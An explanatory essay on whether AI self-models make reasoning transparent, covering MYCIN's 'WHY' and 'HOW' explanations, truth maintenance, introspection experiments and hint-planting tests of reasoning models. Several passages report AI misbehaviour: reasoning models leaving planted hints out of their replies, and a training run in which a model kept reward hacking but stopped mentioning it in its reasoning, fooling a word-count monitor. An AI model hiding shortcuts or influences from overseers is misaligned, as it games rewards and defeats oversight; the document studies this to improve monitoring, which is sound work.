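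Some models are sensitive to whether two reports are independent. Zhang and colleagues found that choices shifted by 75.0 points in GPT-5.4 and 42.3 in GPT-6 Sol when a second messenger's report came from a separate observation instead of the same one. The 13 older models that Schuster and colleagues tested were easier to mislead. All of them favoured a social media user's table of facts over a government source when the user's table was shown twice. Attributing a single copy to two users had much less effect, so the models were apparently responding to repeated text rather than the number of sources.

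All these experiments on disagreement concern reliability. A model could get a perfect score by treating the observers as instruments, some of which share a sensor. A test of beliefs about beliefs would need a case like Mary's, in which the source with the better record has missed the news.

### A source that needs the right question

A reservation computer needs a destination and a date, and a directory needs a surname. A designer can store these formats in the table, and the assistant can fill in the blanks. Mary has no fixed format, because what she needs to hear depends on what she already knows. The assistant can therefore ask her a better question if it has beliefs about her beliefs. If she knows three people called Mike, she can help with a request for "Mike's number" only if she knows which one the assistant means. If they have just been talking about Mike in accounts, "Mike" is enough.

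The assistant must also work out which fact it needs. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that each lack one fact needed to solve them. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must work out how many she has now. It should ask how many she started with, not how many she ate, because the problem already gives that number.

Li and colleagues wrote Known(*x*) when the problem gives the value of *x* or enough information to derive it. A good question asks for an *x* that is not yet known but would make the answer known. The models chose a question from a list. In school mathematics, the lists averaged three or four options, and the best models chose correctly more than 90% of the time. The lists averaged 38 options in logic and 46 in planning how to stack blocks, and no model reached 50% in either. A standard search program that looked ten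 steps ahead scored 99.8% in logic and 93.9% in planning.

Models that could solve a problem could not always find the missing fact. GPT-4o solved at least one complete version of every logic problem but chose the right question for only 27.4% of them. This comparison overstates its problem-solving ability, since each answer was either true or false and one correct answer per problem was enough. In planning, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's score rose from 47.3% to 53.8% when the test included only problems it could solve. The team ran these tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

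QuestBench tests whether a model can identify a gap in its information. It does not test beliefs about other people's beliefs or the reliability of sources, because it assumes that whoever receives the question can answer it correctly. The telephone assistant cannot assume this. If the directory lists one Mike in each department, "Which department is Mike in?" would be the right question by QuestBench's standard. But a user who met Mike once at a party will not know, so the assistant would do better to ask who introduced them.

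## Does a self-model make a machine's reasoning more transparent?

When an assistant gives Mike's number as 321-1234, the user may want to know whether it read the number in a directory, remembered it or made it up. Transparency is the degree to which people can find out how a system reached its answer. A self-model, meaning whatever in a system represents its own knowledge, abilities or processes, could improve transparency by letting the system report what it did, but only if the report is accurate. Some programs of the 1970s gave accurate reports because they used the same stored items to reach their conclusions and to explain them.

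### "Why" and "how" in MYCIN

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It was an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules, in this case several hundred. According to one rule, there is suggestive evidence that an organism is a bacteroides if it is gram-negative (does not hold a certain stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic (lives without oxygen). MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it took each rule whose conclusion was an organism's identity and tried to establish the rule's conditions by applying other rules or asking the doctor.

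When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could respond by typing "WHY". If the question was whether the organism was anaerobic, MYCIN would print the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions it had already established and what it could conclude if the remaining condition held. A second "WHY" produced the larger goal, such as choosing a drug. "HOW" worked in the other direction, from a conclusion to the rules behind it. MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. If a doctor asked why it had not considered streptococcus, it could print the rule that would have led to that conclusion and the condition that had failed, for instance that the organism must be round.

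Randall Davis's companion program to MYCIN, TEIRESIAS (1976), let an expert who disagreed with a diagnosis follow the "HOW" answers to the faulty or missing rule and correct it. TEIRESIAS also kept summaries of the rules. When an expert added a rule about an organism's category that mentioned the culture site and the infection, TEIRESIAS could point out that most such rules also mentioned where the organism had entered the body, and offer to add that condition. This behaviour is hard to explain without ascribing to the program beliefs about its own rules. The "WHY" and "HOW" answers can be explained without such beliefs, because MYCIN only had to print its record of goals and rules.

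MYCIN could accurately report which rules it had used, but it could not explain why they were good rules. William Clancey pointed this out in 1983, using the rule against giving tetracycline to young children as an example. The drug discolours growing teeth, but the rule contained only the age and the drug, so MYCIN could not give that reason.

A program can explain itself without much of a self-model. *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness* (Schubert, 2005) makes this point about SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for moving simulated blocks. When users asked SHRDLU why it had moved a block, it named the goal that the move served, but Schubert noted that it "didn't really understand its own explanations".

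### Storing the reasons for each belief

In 1979 Jon Doyle, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a general method for keeping this kind of record. His truth maintenance system runs alongside a program that draws inferences, and it stores one or more justifications for each statement. A justification has two lists. The first contains statements that the program must currently believe, and the second contains statements that it must currently *not* believe. The system labels every statement "in" or "out":

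*P* is in if and only if, for at least one of its justifications, everything on the first list is in and everything on the second list is out.

The support must also not be circular. "Out" means the program has no valid reason to believe *P*, which is different from believing *P* is false.

Suppose the assistant believes that Mike's number is 321-1234. The first list contains "the directory gives 321-1234 for Mike", and the second contains "Mike has changed his number". If Lisa mentions that Mike has changed his number, the belief goes out, along with everything that depended on it, such as the plan to dial 321-1234. If Lisa then realises she meant a different Mike, the belief comes back in without the program deriving it again.

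The second list records what the program assumes. When two beliefs conflict, Doyle's system follows the justifications backwards until it reaches beliefs that depend on such assumptions, and gives up one of those beliefs. If a call to 321-1234 reaches a dentist, the system can find that its belief about Mike's number depended on the assumption that he hadn't moved, and leave unrelated beliefs unchanged.

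### Pedigrees of beliefs

In his 1995 list of what a robot should be able to observe in its own mind, McCarthy included how it arrived at its current beliefs, which he called their pedigrees. He expected most of its important beliefs to come from reasoning that later information could overturn, so it would need to view them critically. He also wanted it to keep a journal of physical and intellectual events, and to be able to answer "Why don't I believe P?"

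For any statement the program has considered but doesn't believe, Doyle's records show why. The assistant may have no justification for "Mike's number is 321-1234", in which case it needs to find a source. It may have a justification that lacks a premise because the directory has no entry for Mike, in which case it needs to try another directory. Or its justification may fail because Mike has changed his number, in which case it needs to ask him.

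McCarthy, however, wanted pedigrees to be sentences that the program could reason with, or at least to be observable in a way that would produce such sentences. Suppose the assistant finds that Mike's number is out of date. With Doyle's system, it can withdraw that number and everything derived from it. If it can also reason from a second-order belief such as "I took these forty numbers from the same old directory", it can conclude that the other numbers are doubtful too, even without evidence against any of them individually.

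Such beliefs also help people when a conclusion depends on what the system does *not* know. Schubert imagined a household robot that tells its owner there were no phone calls while the owner was away. The robot has no record that the phone stayed silent, so it argues that it was conscious and within earshot of the phone, would have heard any ring, remembers such events for at least several days, and remembers none. These premises are all about the robot, and the owner can check each one and see where the mistake could lie if somebody did call. The owner would have no premises to check if a program simply answered "no calls" whenever a search found nothing.

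### Why readable memory is not readable belief

In 1979, McCarthy wrote that introspection should in principle be easier for programs than for people, because a program's whole memory is open to inspection. A program with enough spare storage could predict its own reaction to an input by simulating itself. But if it could predict an action faster than it could perform it, it could then refuse to perform it. McCarthy considered this a paradox and concluded that self-simulation must be slow.

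The remark is true of MYCIN, where anyone who can read the memory can read the rules. But the same 1979 paper contains the best argument against extending it to other machines. McCarthy considered why anyone would ascribe beliefs to a program whose complete listing we have. Among his reasons were that a simulation might be a billion times too slow and that the beliefs might be easier to understand than the listing. He also observed that people often repair a program by first diagnosing a false belief, then examining only enough detail to find how the program represents that belief and what caused it. The listing is useful to them because they already have a description of the program in terms of beliefs.

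Anyone with a copy of an open language model can read all its weights and activations, but none of these numbers is labelled "Mike's number". Reading a belief from them requires something like McCarthy's *B*(*s*, *p*), which specifies whether a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. For a language model, researchers have to discover this relation by experiment.

The available labels are still rough. They are short descriptions that researchers publish for the features they find with sparse autoencoders, the tools that revealed the known-name features. To test a description, researchers can give it to another model, which predicts where in a text the feature will be active. Li, Guo and colleagues ran this test on published descriptions of features in Llama 3.1 8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). The correlation between predicted and actual activity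 averaged about 0.43, where 1 would be perfect. Some of the shortfall may come from the predicting model, but Li and colleagues also found errors in the descriptions.

A language model lacks even this much access to itself unless its training provides it. Engineers can inspect its weights, but the model has access only to the activations those weights produce. Its text reflects those activations only in the ways that training has rewarded.

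### Describing one method and using another

The Anthropic researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal in 2025 also studied how the model adds. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out the last digit using what amounts to a memorised table in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

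The model probably learned to add and to explain addition under different training pressures. It learned to add, by whatever method the network could support, because correct sums helped it predict the next token. It learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the 1. Lindsey observes that training data contain many demonstrations of introspection, so a model can imitate an introspective person whether or not it is inspecting itself.

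The model correctly explained how to add 36 and 59, and a pupil could use the explanation. But it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know which sums the model was likely to get wrong, because it doesn't indicate that the model estimates the size of the total. An error in that estimate would produce a different kind of wrong answer from an error in carrying.

People who know that 6 and 9 make 15 cannot describe how the number came to mind either. But people who have just carried a 1 on paper can usually say that they did, which suggests looking at models that write out their steps.

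### Does written reasoning admit to using a hint?

Reasoning models write a long working text before they reply. Products often hide this text from users or show only a summary, while developers can read all of it. The text looks like the closest thing a language model has to MYCIN's record, since later tokens depend on earlier ones. But the network also does a lot of computation for each token, and not all of it necessarily appears in the text.

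Researchers test this by planting a hint. They give the model a multiple-choice question, first alone and then with an indication that the answer is B. If the model picks B only when the hint is present, the hint very probably caused the choice. They then check whether the hint appears in the written reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that two reasoning models usually left it out.

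More recent results are less one-sided. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports large differences between families of models. Hints based on social pressure, such as a user favouring one answer, went unmentioned more often than hints that involved breaking a rule. Three open models acknowledged the hint in nearly all of their working texts but almost never in their replies. The rates were 93.0% in working texts and 0% in replies for GPT-OSS-120B, 97.8% and 3.0% for Step-3.5-Flash, and 97.8% and 5.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A user who saw only the reply would therefore rarely learn about the hint, though an overseer who read the working text usually would.

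The totals depend heavily on the method used to decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. When a language model classified the texts, 69.7% counted as acknowledging the hint. A search for set phrases, backed by a second model, gave 82.6%. For hints in which somebody favoured an answer, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Comparisons between studies that use different methods are therefore weak evidence that newer models have become more or less open. A text can also mention a hint in passing, then give other reasons for the answer.

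### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers who find bad behaviour in a model's working text may be tempted to penalise it there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the text in which the model reasoned. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut the designers did not want.

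Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

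An overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had actually grown worse. If shortcuts became 26% more common overall, as the signs in the solutions suggest, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

The penalty is the most plausible cause, because the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout a comparison run in which engineers exempted its reasoning from the penalty. The evidence comes from a single small run, but the mechanism is easy to understand. A model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by not writing about it, and the second may be easier to learn.

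MYCIN could not have gone wrong in this way because its explanations and conclusions came from the same rules, so changing one changed the other. In a language model, training can change one without changing the other. The better a model is at controlling what its written reasoning contains, the less an overseer can infer from what is missing. Cheng also reports that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

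### Training models to describe their own decisions

If training can make a system's report differ from the process it describes, training may also be able to make the two match. Such training requires knowing the correct report in advance, and researchers have found two ways to do this.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, put the process there themselves, using the design that Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau later applied to Qwen3 32B. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to choose for 100 characters with hidden random weights. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two flats and preferred the one with the higher total,

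Σ*i* *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight, from −100 to 100, of an attribute such as ceiling height, and *x*ᵢ is the flat's value on that attribute. The models saw 50 choices per character.

The team then worked out from 50 new choices per character which weights each model was really using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The models could not look back at their own choices, and common sense was no help, since Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. In a second stage, the team trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlation between reported and actual weights:

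| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the new weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices alone | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The best correlation that researchers have found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The training also carried over to preferences that nobody had instilled. The team gave another 100 characters new kinds of choice, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, and let the models decide as they normally would. Report training raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. This result is harder to interpret because an outside observer might guess Jean Valjean's cereal preferences equally well, and the experiment did not include one for comparison.

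Plunkett and colleagues did not establish how the models reported their weights accurately. Training a model on Macbeth's choices may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly, without any introspection. Their later work with Atkinson is some evidence against this, because it found that choosing and reporting partly shared components in accurate models. All of these decisions were also weighted sums of five attributes, and a model that can report such weights may still be unable to report accurately how it does addition.

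### Training models to explain their own activations

Li and colleagues determined what the correct reports were by intervening on a model. They kept one model fixed as the target and trained others, including a copy of the target, to explain it. Training could make the copy differ from the target, so this is self-explanation only in a loose sense.

One task used planted hints. The team added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether the answer of the target, Qwen3 8B, changed when they removed the line. The explainer had to predict whether it would change and to what. In another task, the team ran the target on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and had the explainer predict the effect. The scores are the percentage of predictions that were right in full:

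| Explainer of Qwen3 8B | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 8.9 | 5.0 |

The team had chosen the questions so that the hint made a difference in about half of them, but the untrained model predicted a difference only 8.6% of the time. This model could therefore learn to explain a hint's influence but did not do so by default.

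A correct prediction about a hint's effect is useful to an overseer, but it doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached its reply. The trained copy could make this prediction by working out its reply with and without the hint, much as the models Binder and colleagues studied could predict their replies by simulating them.

The third task comes closer to reading a state. The team inserted a feature of Llama 3.1 8B into an explainer, which had to describe what kind of text activates it. They then tried the explainers on ordinary activations, which they had not met in training. The first column of results shows how well the descriptions matched the published labels, out of 100. The second is the correlation between actual activity and the activity that the descriptions predict:

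| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 0.21 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 0.39 |

The copy did better than a much larger model from its own family and far better than Qwen. It also learned quickly, reaching 71 to 89% of its final scores on four measures with 0.8% of the training features, while Qwen reached 24 to 66%. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier and different model, did just as well as the copy. The advantage seems to come from having activations similar to the target's, which a closely related model also has. The larger model scored only 0.13 on ordinary activations before the team gave it a better way to translate the target's activations into its own, so part of its disadvantage came from poor translation.

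The third task therefore gives no evidence of privileged access under the strict standard, which requires that no closely related model can do as well. This hardly matters for transparency, because a developer could train a copy or an earlier version of the working model to explain it, and leave the working model unchanged. People could then question a model of the machine's reasoning that is separate from the machine.

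It is still unclear how far such training generalizes. The explainers worked on new features and, less well, on kinds of activation they had not been trained on. The team trained a separate explainer for each kind of question, so the results do not show that a model trained to report the influence of hints would also describe its arithmetic correctly. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. They add that a system that understands itself better may also be better at deception, a worry Lindsey shares.

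### "I am unsure" and "this is how I got it"

A user about to dial a phone number from an assistant mostly needs to know how likely the number is to be right. The assistant meets that need if it adds "I am unsure about this" when its answer is likely to be wrong, wherever its confidence comes from. Measuring calibration and discrimination is enough to check whether it does.

An overseer who wants to know why the assistant keeps dialling wrong numbers has to know whether an answer came from an old directory, a faded memory or invention. "I am unsure" fits all three equally well, and counting right answers cannot show whether the assistant's account of the source is true. Conversely, a program that prints every look-up it performs but gives no estimate of its reliability is completely open to an engineer and of little help to the caller.

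Schubert distinguished transparency to users from theoretical transparency, which lets an expert examine how the system represents what it knows. He thought transparency to users was crucial for trust in programs that plan, give medical advice or tutor, and that these programs should tell users the assumptions behind their answers. "I took this from last year's directory and am assuming that Mike hasn't moved" is more useful to a caller than a bare percentage, because the caller may know that Mike moved in March. Doyle's second list holds this assumption. A language model can write the same sentence without keeping such a list, and the caller cannot tell whether it keeps one.

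### Changing the state to see whether the report follows

An experimenter can test whether a model's report about its internal state depends on that state by changing the state and checking whether the report changes too. Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness requires this causal link. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because developers trained it to. In that case, it would give the same description whatever its internals were.

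MYCIN passes the test because of how it was built. If an engineer deletes a rule, MYCIN stops both using it and citing it. To test Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds, an experimenter could disable the path that estimates the size of the sum. If the answers went wrong and the model still described carrying the 1, that would confirm that its account didn't come from the process that produced its answers.

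Suppose an assistant reports that it took Mike's number from an email earlier in the conversation, but the number also appears in the model's training data. An experimenter can test the report by blocking information from the email from reaching the answer, or by changing the digits in the email. If the assistant gives the new number after the digits are changed, the email was the source and the report was right. If it gives the old number and still cites the email, the report was wrong in the altered case, and the original report becomes doubtful.

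The second outcome does not prove that the email played no part originally. In Doyle's system, a belief can have two justifications and survive the loss of either. Similarly, a network may contain a spare route that takes over when an experimenter blocks the first. To rule this out, the experimenter must also block the route from memory, both alone and together with the route from the email.

A model's report can depend on its internal state and still be false. In one of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 where it made no sense. When they asked about it, the model called the word an accident. They then repeated the trial, but added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply. This time the model called the word intentional. Its account of its intentions depended on an earlier internal state,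 which is good evidence that the account was not based on the text alone. But the researchers had inserted the word in both trials, so the second account was false. A full test must therefore check both that the report changes with the state and that it describes the process that produced the answer.
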